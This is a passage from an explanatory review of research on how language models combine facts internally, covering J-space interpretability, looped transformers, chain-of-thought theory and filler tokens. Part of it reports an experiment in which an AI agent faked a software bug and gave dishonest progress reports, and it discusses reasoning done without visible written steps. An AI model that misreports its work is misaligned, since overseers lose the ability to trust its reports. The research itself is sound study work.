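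In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits this contrast well. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on a made-up world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts. The model saw all 40,000 facts individually, along with 273,600 two-hop questions, but 5 percent of the facts never appeared in any of those questions.

The model memorised its training questions quickly and, after much longer training, could answer new ones perfectly. It learned to use a held-out fact as the first hop, but its accuracy stayed near chance when the second hop was a held-out fact, however long it trained.

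To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at layer 5, where the bridge entity was clearly readable. They replaced the activation there with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. This is like replacing the representation of Lennon that the model reaches through "Imagine" with the one it reaches through another song. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, even when the substitute came from a held-out fact. So the first hop was working, and the lower layers had learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it.

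The problem lay in the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by showing that, for single facts, a linear formula could predict the final activation almost perfectly from the layer 5 activation. The formula did much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had a fact to look up. A held-out fact had only appeared alone, so the model had stored it only in the lower layers, but the second hop takes place in the upper ones.

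In support of this diagnosis, accuracy on the chains that had failed improved substantially after the researchers trained the upper layers on the held-out facts. They presented each fact as a pair of activations instead of words, and gave the model no further two-hop questions.

Like the held-out facts, the fictional facts in Balesni and colleagues' test chains, such as "Hay was born in Showing", had never served as a second hop in training, and the models failed. The identity of Scala's creator is a real fact, and a model has probably seen it in many contexts where it had to infer that Scala was the topic. If this explanation is right, models should also fail on chains that lead from a real fact to a fictional one. The mixed experiment doesn't test this because it used only chains that lead from fictional facts to real ones.

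Ordinary text may also give models too little practice at combining facts. Zhang and colleagues' training data had 7.2 two-hop questions for every underlying fact. According to research reviewed by Pan and colleagues, natural text often contains too few examples of combined facts for a model to move from memorising facts to chaining them, and the amount of training data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of hops. Both would help explain why recent models are so poor at answering four-hop questions from memory.

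### Going through the layers again

A model that could go through the same layers twice would not need a second copy of each fact in its higher layers. A looped transformer does this by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block. Like Tirosh and colleagues' feedback channel, this lets a result return to lower layers without first being turned into a word.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their model so that one block of four layers ran twice. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions whose second hop was a held-out fact, and 84 percent of questions where both hops were held-out facts. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, it scored 79 and 66 percent. A model with a Llama-style design did somewhat worse but still answered most questions correctly.

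Looping also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues compared the entity's activation at layer 5 with the activation at layer 1 when the model reads the entity's name. The cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated activations and 1 for those that point in the same direction, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model. The shared layers had pushed the looped model towards representing an entity it had worked out much like one it had read.

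Chains of ten facts show more clearly how such a model moves from one entity to the next. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied a model with one block of four layers that runs six times. The model had learned all its facts in training, and the question gave only the starting entity and the list of relations to follow. Although training had rewarded only the final answer, linear probes could still read the intermediate entities from the model's activations, where they emerged in the order of the chain.

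To test whether the model used these entities, the researchers took the last one that a probe could read confidently and replaced it with an entity from another chain. They changed only part of the activation at one word:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h).

Here h is the original activation, h_donor is the activation from the other chain, and P keeps only the directions that a probe uses to tell entities apart. Both chains had the same relations left to follow, so the researchers knew which answer the new entity should lead to.

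When they made the change at any point from the second loop to the fifth, the model gave that answer 79 to 97 percent of the time. Altering random directions by the same amount produced that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often. One loop after the change, the next two entities along the new chain had usually appeared, the third had appeared in 31 to 71 percent of cases, and the fourth had hardly ever appeared. Each loop through the four layers therefore moved the model about two or three steps along the chain, which is how six loops can cover ten hops.

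When the replacement was the same entity reached by a different route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5 percent of cases. The model passes along an entity that it can use in the same way wherever it came from, so the entity is a symbol in the sense of being discrete and reusable. This is cleaner evidence than the Dallas example, but the model's entire vocabulary is only 217 tokens. Massoli and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish whether models trained on natural text retrieve and combine facts in the same way.

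## Are unspoken intermediate results held in word-like form?

The looped transformer that followed chains of ten facts passed symbols from one step to the next, but a symbol doesn't have to resemble a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closest to testing whether large language models hold unspoken results in word-like form. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce particular words, then tested whether the model also uses those activations to reason.

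Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A shared workspace takes in a small amount of information at a time and broadcasts it to these processors, so that a person can talk about it, keep it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which announced the research, contrasts deliberately planning where to go shopping with the posture adjustments the brain makes unnoticed. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that being conscious of something simply means that it has entered this workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences,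 and their experiments concern only what a model can do with information.

### Finding the words a model is disposed to say

To choose each token, a transformer multiplies its final activation by a fixed grid of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Applying W_U directly to a middle layer's activation works less well, because the remaining layers normally transform that activation first. The Jacobian lens estimates the effect of those layers.

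Suppose h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it will alter the final activations at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t records how much each number in the final activation at position t′ responds to a small change in each number in h_ℓ,t. In a single prompt, this would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing in that prompt. To isolate the general disposition, the researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

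J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t), for t′ ≥ t.

They could then convert any activation from layer ℓ into words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the converted activation, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add to one. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later, on average across contexts.

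As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers and there are only two words, "spider" and "ant". J_ℓ turns (x, y) into (2x, x + y), and W_U scores "spider" by the first number of the result and "ant" by the second. If we leave out the rescaling, the activation (3, −1) becomes (6, 2), so "spider" scores 6 and "ant" scores 2. Together, J_ℓ and W_U give "spider" the direction (2, 0) in layer ℓ and "ant" the direction (1, 1).

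A real model has a direction like this for every token. It has more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation, whether or not it had much to do with words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by restricting the combinations:

h_J = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, where every aᵢ is at least zero.

The v's are word directions, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the combination of this kind closest to it. In every layer, these components account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

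The Jacobian lens found intermediate steps more reliably than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, on six sets of prompts where those steps were known. The logit lens omits J_ℓ, and the tuned lens uses a conversion trained to predict the model's output. The tuned lens often showed the final answer in layers where the model was apparently still computing something else.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Coherent words appeared from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, and the last few layers mainly represented the next token.

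### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A model might represent a word merely because it is about to write it. To rule this out, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", followed in later layers by "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers it showed the rest of "crookedly". The model had apparently computed the intermediate result and the answer without writing either.

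Over many such trials, the right content appeared often when the prompt asked the model to think about it, and almost never when the prompt didn't mention it. But merely mentioning a concept or a sum had nearly as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it, so most of this effect isn't evidence of deliberate control. The model did show some control in suppressing a concept. The concept appeared less often when the prompt said it was irrelevant than when the prompt merely mentioned it, although telling the model not to think about it made little difference.

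The J-space can also hold a label that the rest of the activations don't match. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" became much stronger in the J-space. But the instruction hardly moved a probe that they had trained to recognise real Python and then stripped of its J-space component. They found the same pattern for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. Real examples, by contrast, moved the probes by three to six standard deviations.

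### Swapping the middle step

To test whether a model relies on the words in its J-space, the researchers exchanged one for another inside its activations. They measured how much of each word's direction an activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

V holds the two word directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them.

| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
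|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Give the opposite of 小 (small), in Chinese | "big" for "long" | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Complete a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Choose A or B after a good result from A | "repeat" for "switch" | A | B |

On 50 two-hop prompts like the spider example, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the middle-step swap didn't work just by inserting the answer, which could happen if the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6". In that case, both swaps should work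 at the same depth.

The lens is also designed to find directions that affect what a model says, so large effects from changing them would not be surprising. The researchers therefore represented each middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped the two parts separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

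The J-space component held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it produced the expected answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder produced it 28 percent of the time, and only 6 percent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. This is the study's best evidence that models hold unspoken results in a word-like form. It applies to two-hop questions whose middle step a word can name, and even there 39 percent of the J-space swaps failed.

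Global workspace theory also predicts that many processes can read the same content. To test this, the researchers gave the model prompts about France's capital, language, continent and other attributes, and replaced "France" with another country in the J-space. The same swap should make every answer fit the new country. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Across countries, number words, months and animals, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space.

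The model's middle-layer MLPs also amplify word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads are particularly good at copying word directions to later positions. To find out what these heads do, the researchers added a word direction, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a prompt, then asked it to report any implanted thought. It named the right word 54 percent of the time. Switching off the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that copy word directions best reduced this to 9 percent, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

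The couplet and the choice between A and B both involve some planning. Swapping the planned rhyme changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning", so the plan was already affecting what the model wrote. But none of the experiments asked a model to follow a route, locate an object or combine two spatial cues.

### Tasks that don't need the J-space

As described earlier, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Sonnet 4.5's reports and inferences but not the language it wrote in, although "Spanish" was in its J-space in both cases. The researchers found the same result in all eight passages they tried.

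Counting characters gave a slightly different result. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires some record of line length. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it wrote these continuations. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not change where the model broke its lines. Across 11 passages, the model seems to have put the count into word-like form only when it had to report it or do something further with it.

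To see which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared directions for the intact model's ten most likely next words, to avoid simply blocking its output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

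Gurnee and colleagues then tested the altered Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out and picking an answer from a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on analogies, decoding a cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that when the model writes out the steps, it doesn't have to hold the results in its J-space.

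They interpret the pattern as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The two-hop results fit this well, but the other tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. The tasks on which performance held up mostly asked for a choice, a label or words already in a passage, while many of those on which it fell required the model to produce new words. Trivia questions usually need only one fact, and translation seems fairly routine for a language model. Removing word directions may therefore have made it harder for the model to find the right words as well as to reason. Sparing the directions for the most likely next words would reduce this problem, but would not protect words that the model planned to write later.

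The verbal account predicts that a model without word-like content can still report single facts but cannot combine them. The failure on two-hop questions fits this prediction, but the failure on trivia questions suggests that the model may also have had trouble reporting single facts.

### How much does the J-space hold?

Researchers estimate that around 25 of the J-space's word directions are active at once in the middle layers. They rebuilt activations from more and more of these directions until adding another improved the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction.

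Several active words can relate to a single idea, so a model with 25 of them isn't necessarily holding 25 ideas. After reading "shark" at the start of a list, for example, Sonnet 4.5 also had "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean" in its J-space. Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 would be far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but suggest that many of the active words describe aspects of a single object or scene.

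To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which words were among the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six that the model had already read appeared at any one time across all the middle layers combined, but only one or two appeared at a single layer. The number didn't grow as the list got longer, because older words dropped out.

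When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the list. If the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. A word could stay in the J-space for a long time if the category didn't change, so new material seems to matter more than time.

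"About six" is the number of unrelated words that pass a particular threshold, so it depends partly on where the researchers set that threshold. It is not a limit on the words available to the model, since attention may still retrieve older ones from earlier positions.

The researchers also tested whether two thoughts compete for space. While copying a sentence, Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and the calculation 3² − 2. When one of the two concepts was present at a token, the other was present 46 percent of the time, close to the 53 percent expected if they were independent. A concept and the result of the calculation shared a token only 9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 29 percent.

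The model mostly dealt with this by putting them at different tokens. "Seven" still reached the top five words somewhere in the sentence in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when the model had only the sum to do. So the extra load did interfere with the arithmetic, but the researchers measured whether the answer appeared in the J-space, not whether the model could give it correctly. They also didn't compare a verbal distraction with an equally difficult non-verbal one.

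### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction for each token, so it works poorly for anything that has no one-token name. It could show "blackmail" only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stopped just before the word, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages to get a direction for the word. Swapping the template-lens direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the ordinary lens's directions for the first tokens of the two names did not have this effect.

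The template lens handles longer words, but it still finds only what a word can name. If a model stored the red door's position as a point on an internal map, both lenses would probably miss it. Most of the variance in the activations lies outside the J-space. Much of that variance seems to concern grammar and other details of the text, but some could be non-verbal content that the model uses to reason.

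Numbers are a particular concern for navigation. The swaps with number words may have failed because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Their analysis of "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" in Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a model can hold some parts of a calculation in word-like form but not others. Swapping the intermediate result 21 for 63 made 133 (63 * 2 + 7) the model's top answer. The model also had "doubled" in its J-space, and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 * 3 + 7). But swapping the 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to have happened outside the J-space. A model might likewise hold the red door's position in word-like form after computing it in some other way.

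The lens also lists words without showing how they fit together. If it showed "red", "blue", "three" and "four", we wouldn't know which door was at which distance. The model could track those pairings with binding tags like the ones Feng and Steinhardt found, which don't name anything and so might not show up in the lens.

Researchers could test this on the door problem the way Gurnee and colleagues tested two-hop questions. They would use a probe to find the model's representation of the red door's position, split it into its J-space component and the remainder, and swap each part with its counterpart from a problem where the door is somewhere else. If only the J-space swap changed where the model places the key, the model would be using a word-like form for the door's position. It would be using some other form if swapping the remainder changed the key's location even with the J-space component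 held fixed.

### Sudden entry, missing loops and outside checks

Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels between the J-space and the human workspace, but they raise several objections. One is that the first version of the Anthropic research did not show anything like what they call ignition, the sudden entry of information into the human workspace. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, a person's brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself or dies away.

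Gurnee and colleagues then added a test with ambiguous words. They replaced a country's name at the input with a mixture of two countries:

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A.

Here e_A and e_B are the input vectors for the two countries, and α sets the balance between them. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as α increased. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, where coherent words also start to appear in the J-space, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as α increased. Even with the most evenly balanced mixtures, the activation in the middle layers was usually close to one country in any given sentence.

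This is reasonable evidence of a sudden choice between two readings of a word. It is less clear that the choice marks entry into a workspace, because the activations outside the J-space also came to favour one country, though somewhat later and less sharply. The test also gives little evidence about whether two partial results, such as the positions of two doors, would compete in the same way.

The other major difference is that loops between brain areas can keep a thought active, whereas a standard transformer has no loops within a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache accept two partial substitutes. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, much as a loop would over time, and each token the model writes feeds back into the next pass. Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer has less need to keep a result active, since attention can retrieve it from an earlier position. The number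 of layers still limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass, but the lack of loops bears more on whether a model could be conscious than on whether its partial results resemble words.

Outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, so tests on open models are important. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited, including one from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code, but they say they don't yet know how the J-space varies with model size.

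### Disposed to be said, or stored as speech?

On average, a word direction in the J-space makes the model more likely to say that word, but this doesn't mean that the model is about to say it or is silently reciting it.

In one experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a country that the sentence was not describing. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier workspace layers made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but had little effect when the task was to name the country the sentence was describing. So the model was using the direction to avoid saying "France", even though the direction normally promotes that word. In later layers, removing it made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, which suggests that by then the direction was mainly preparing the output.

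The link between speaking and silent reasoning also showed up in training. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted unfinished tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a thoughtful reflection. They then tested the model without interrupting it, on cases where an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection, it rose back to 0.22, which suggests that the improvement depended on directions for words the model had not written.

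Even so, these representations differ considerably from the sounds in the human phonological loop. The words that accompany "shark" in the J-space are related to it by meaning, and Sonnet 4.5 used the English word "big" to produce an answer in Chinese. The researchers didn't test whether words that sound or look alike interfere with one another, so we can't rule out that form matters too. But the J-space looks more like a set of concepts with words attached than like inner speech.

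Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this format is convenient because a language model mostly takes in words and can act only by producing them. If that is the reason, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part to its workspace, a prediction they have not tested.

The verbal account of reorientation needs more than individual words, because it relies on grammar to join the cues. A list containing "left", "blue" and "wall" would fit several arrangements. Gurnee and colleagues built an "oracle lens" that describes activations in short phrases. On a prompt about a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it produced "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" But the oracle is a language model trained to write phrases, so the grammar may have come from the oracle and not from the activations.

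## What do written intermediate steps add?

The tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that writing out intermediate steps can replace some of the work that a model otherwise does internally. Writing them out might do this in three ways. A model that writes "The red door is at (3, 0)" runs through its layers many more times before it has to answer, which allows more computation. The model also stores a result that it can look up later. Finally, "(3, 0)" may be easier to combine with "two squares north" than whatever the activations contained before.

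### A sequence longer than the model is deep

A twelve-sided die has 60 orientations in which it fills the same space. If you turn it repeatedly from one of these to another, the result depends on the order of the turns. Tracking the die's orientation is about as hard as following five objects through a series of shuffles, and probably neither task has a shortcut that works at every length. Even a model that combines neighbouring turns in pairs needs more layers as the sequence grows. A trained model can't add layers, so it has to fail once the sequence is long enough.

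*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured where small transformers fail on this problem. Without written steps, a two-layer model could follow about 8 turns, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110, even though training had given them the correct result after every turn. The longest sequences had 128 turns, which may have limited the eight-layer result.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit set by the number of layers. If the model writes the die's orientation after each turn, that orientation becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, and the model only has to combine it with one new turn. The hundredth turn therefore takes no more layers than the first. Four-layer models that learned to write every orientation were right 100 percent of the time at every length the researchers tested.

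### What theorists have proved

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. A transformer with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, however long the text is. Each gate can read many inputs at once, and some gates output the majority value of their inputs, which makes the circuit good at counting. The problems that such circuits can solve at a reasonable size form a class called TC⁰. Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles is a problem in a class called NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

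In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that, if this belief is correct, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, or solve systems of linear equations of every size, in a single pass. Yet they could design small transformers that do both by writing out the steps in ordinary mathematical notation. Five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, however long the problem is. They describe this as an increase in "effective depth", because each written result goes back into the first layer as input.

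The number of written steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what a transformer can compute with different numbers of steps on an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Follow any system that has a fixed set of states |
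| Any fixed power of n | Any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

Following directions on a fixed map belongs in the third row. A walker on a four-by-four grid who can face four ways is always in one of 64 states, and each move leads from one state to another, so one written step per move is enough. Checking whether a network of one-way streets connects two places is harder. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for this uses a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length.

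*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why very short chains add so little. If a chain has only about log n tokens, a wide network can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. With longer chains, there are too many possibilities for this to be feasible. The paper also proves that T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. The model writes the value of one gate at each step, and later steps look up the values they need.

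These proofs depend on simplifying assumptions. Feng and colleagues and Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text, while Li, Liu and colleagues mostly keep it fixed, which makes a single pass even weaker. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also need an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered design. More importantly, the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The limits on a single pass apply only beyond some length that the proofs don't specify, so they are little help in judging whether a large model can follow six moves in a single pass.

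Written steps also give a model more feedback during training, which could explain some of their benefit. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this by training some models to output every intermediate result without feeding it back in. The extra feedback alone was not enough on five-object shuffles. Models without written steps mostly stayed near 20 percent accuracy, the level of guessing one of five positions, while models that wrote the steps learned the task well.

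### Taking the steps away

He and colleagues derived a limit that holds for any transformer, however it was trained. If an experimenter replaces the written steps with text that doesn't depend on them, the model again has only a fixed number of passes and can do no better than the best shallow circuit. Assuming again that the theorists' conjecture is correct, the model can then only guess on long sequences of turns of the die, and a guess is right one time in 60, or 1.7 percent. When the researchers replaced the small models' steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell from 100 percent to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent.

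In another of their results, models trained to write the orientation only every few turns stayed at chance. This is harder to explain by depth, because the theory doesn't rule out combining a few turns in one pass. A four-layer model can follow about 30 turns in one pass when trained with feedback after each one, so combining two or three should be easy. The likelier problem is that training with less frequent feedback never found the solution.

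He et al. also gave the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt included the starting orientation, the turns and the effect of each turn on every orientation. With four turns, the largest model scored 62 percent when it could write out its reasoning. No model scored above 3 percent without written reasoning, or with filler in its place.

This effect is large, but a lack of depth probably didn't cause it. A large model should have enough layers for four turns, and the models did just as badly on two easier versions of the task that a shallow circuit can solve. They may have struggled to find the right entry in a long table and use it in the next lookup. Writing down each entry would help with that even if the model had enough layers.

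On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, replacing the reasoning of four open models with filler lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. These models had learned to reason at length before answering, so a test that suddenly makes them answer without reasoning may understate what they could do in a single pass.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimate how much models can do without written reasoning. With their colleagues, they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks and used prompts and output restrictions to stop them reasoning in text before they answered. They then fitted a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

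P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

P is the probability that the model answers correctly, t is the time a person typically needs for the question, and b sets how quickly P falls as t increases. h is the value of t at which the model answers correctly half the time.

For GPT-5.5, h was about three minutes. Since 2019, h has doubled about every 373 days, with a wide uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. Earlier research found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

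Three minutes of human work does not measure how many dependent steps a model can take. Some of the questions test recall, and a person may need three minutes to work out something that a model has memorised. The researchers also had no human times for some benchmarks and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, although they found a similar trend using only questions with measured times. Recent open models still fail most questions that chain four facts from memory, so a model could have a fairly long horizon by this measure and still manage only a few dependent steps.

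### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens can be used to separate extra computation from stored results. If a model has to produce 25 dots between the question and its answer, every layer runs at each dot, so the model does more computation, but the dots record nothing about the problem.

The dots let a model do more computation in parallel, such as retrieving several facts at once, but they don't let it take more steps one after another, because a dot carries no result back to the lower layers.

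*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that producing filler before answering can substantially improve a model's accuracy. On systems of equations that require finding an intermediate variable before computing the answer, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 28.7 percent with no filler, 39.2 percent after producing 25 dots, and 45.8 percent after counting to 25. A number can take up more tokens than a dot, so counting may have helped more only because it gave the model more positions. These figures cover the 71 percent of attempts in which the model produced the filler as instructed.

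Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model processes the dots before it has read the problem. According to the same paper, Ryan Greenblatt had earlier found that commercial models improved smoothly on harder problems as filler increased.

Filler doesn't always help. Li, Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a model did no better with dots than when it answered directly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of words such as animal names reduced accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 percent to near zero. The model produced extremely long outputs instead of short answers, so it was probably no longer following the task. On a separate arithmetic task, filler made no difference.

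Dots are a very poor substitute for written steps on some tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) examines the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The idealised transformers it studies can solve this with a chain of written steps about as long as the string, but with dots alone they need a number of dots that grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length. The task is easier for transformers whose heads can average over many positions, because they can count, so the exact gap depends on the idealisation.

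Dots raise accuracy on some problems, so extra computation must account for part of what written reasoning adds. But the content of the steps must also matter, because accuracy on the die problem and on MATH-500 is far lower with dots than with real steps.

### Results that stay on the page

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested which parts of the written text matter. Removing everything except the intermediate results didn't lower performance, and changing one of those results changed the final answer accordingly. In the door problem, this would mean a model could write just "(3, 0)" without the surrounding sentence. If someone changed that to "(5, 0)", the model would put the key at (5, 2).

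This is good evidence that models use written results as storage. Written results also stay available without rehearsal, unlike the words in a person's phonological loop. But the benefit of storage is hard to separate from that of extra depth, because a written result helps partly by giving lower layers access to something that formed in higher ones. An experimenter could separate the two by putting the red door's coordinates in the prompt, which would give the model the result without the forward passes it would have used to work it out.

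Experiments that cut reasoning short are less informative about intermediate results. When He and colleagues kept only the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a competition maths test and then forced an answer, the model scored 13, 33 and 60 percent. The kept part already contained the final answer in 16, 38 and 68 percent of cases, so the model may have copied an answer more often than it built on a partial result. Shuffling the sentences of the full reasoning barely affected accuracy on any model or benchmark, which also suggests that at the end the model mainly has to find the sentence with the answer.

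Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that incomplete reasoning can be worse than none. When limited to half the tokens it would normally use on competition problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17 percent with written reasoning and 53 percent when told to answer directly. Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. A simpler explanation is that the model often ran out of tokens before answering. In He and colleagues' experiment, where the model always had to answer, Qwen3-32B did better with a quarter of its reasoning than with none.

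### Mazes as lists and as drawings

Whether written results are also easier to combine depends on their form, and the same information can be written in different forms. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two text versions of a maze. One listed connected squares, with entries such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)". The other drew the maze in rows of characters, with "#" for a wall and a dot for an open square.

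The researchers gave four models 50 mazes of each size, from five-by-five to nine-by-nine. They asked for the shortest route as a series of coordinates, either alone, preceded by reasoning, or followed by an explanation. The table shows the percentage correct on five-by-five mazes for each format, in that order.

| Model | Maze as a list | Maze as a drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 / 86 / 78 | 34 / 34 / 30 |
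| GPT-5 mini | 32 / 30 / 16 | 32 / 32 / 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 78 / 74 | 0 / 26 / 32 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 / 74 / 80 | 16 / 30 / 12 |

When Gemini reasoned before answering, it solved 86 percent of the mazes given as lists of connected squares but 34 percent of those drawn in text. On nine-by-nine mazes, it solved 42 percent of the listed ones and 14 percent of the drawn ones. This is probably because a list puts connected squares next to each other in the text, so a model can look up where it can go from a given square. In a drawing, the square below comes a whole row later, and the model has to work out which characters line up. GPT-5 mini, however, did about equally well with both formats.

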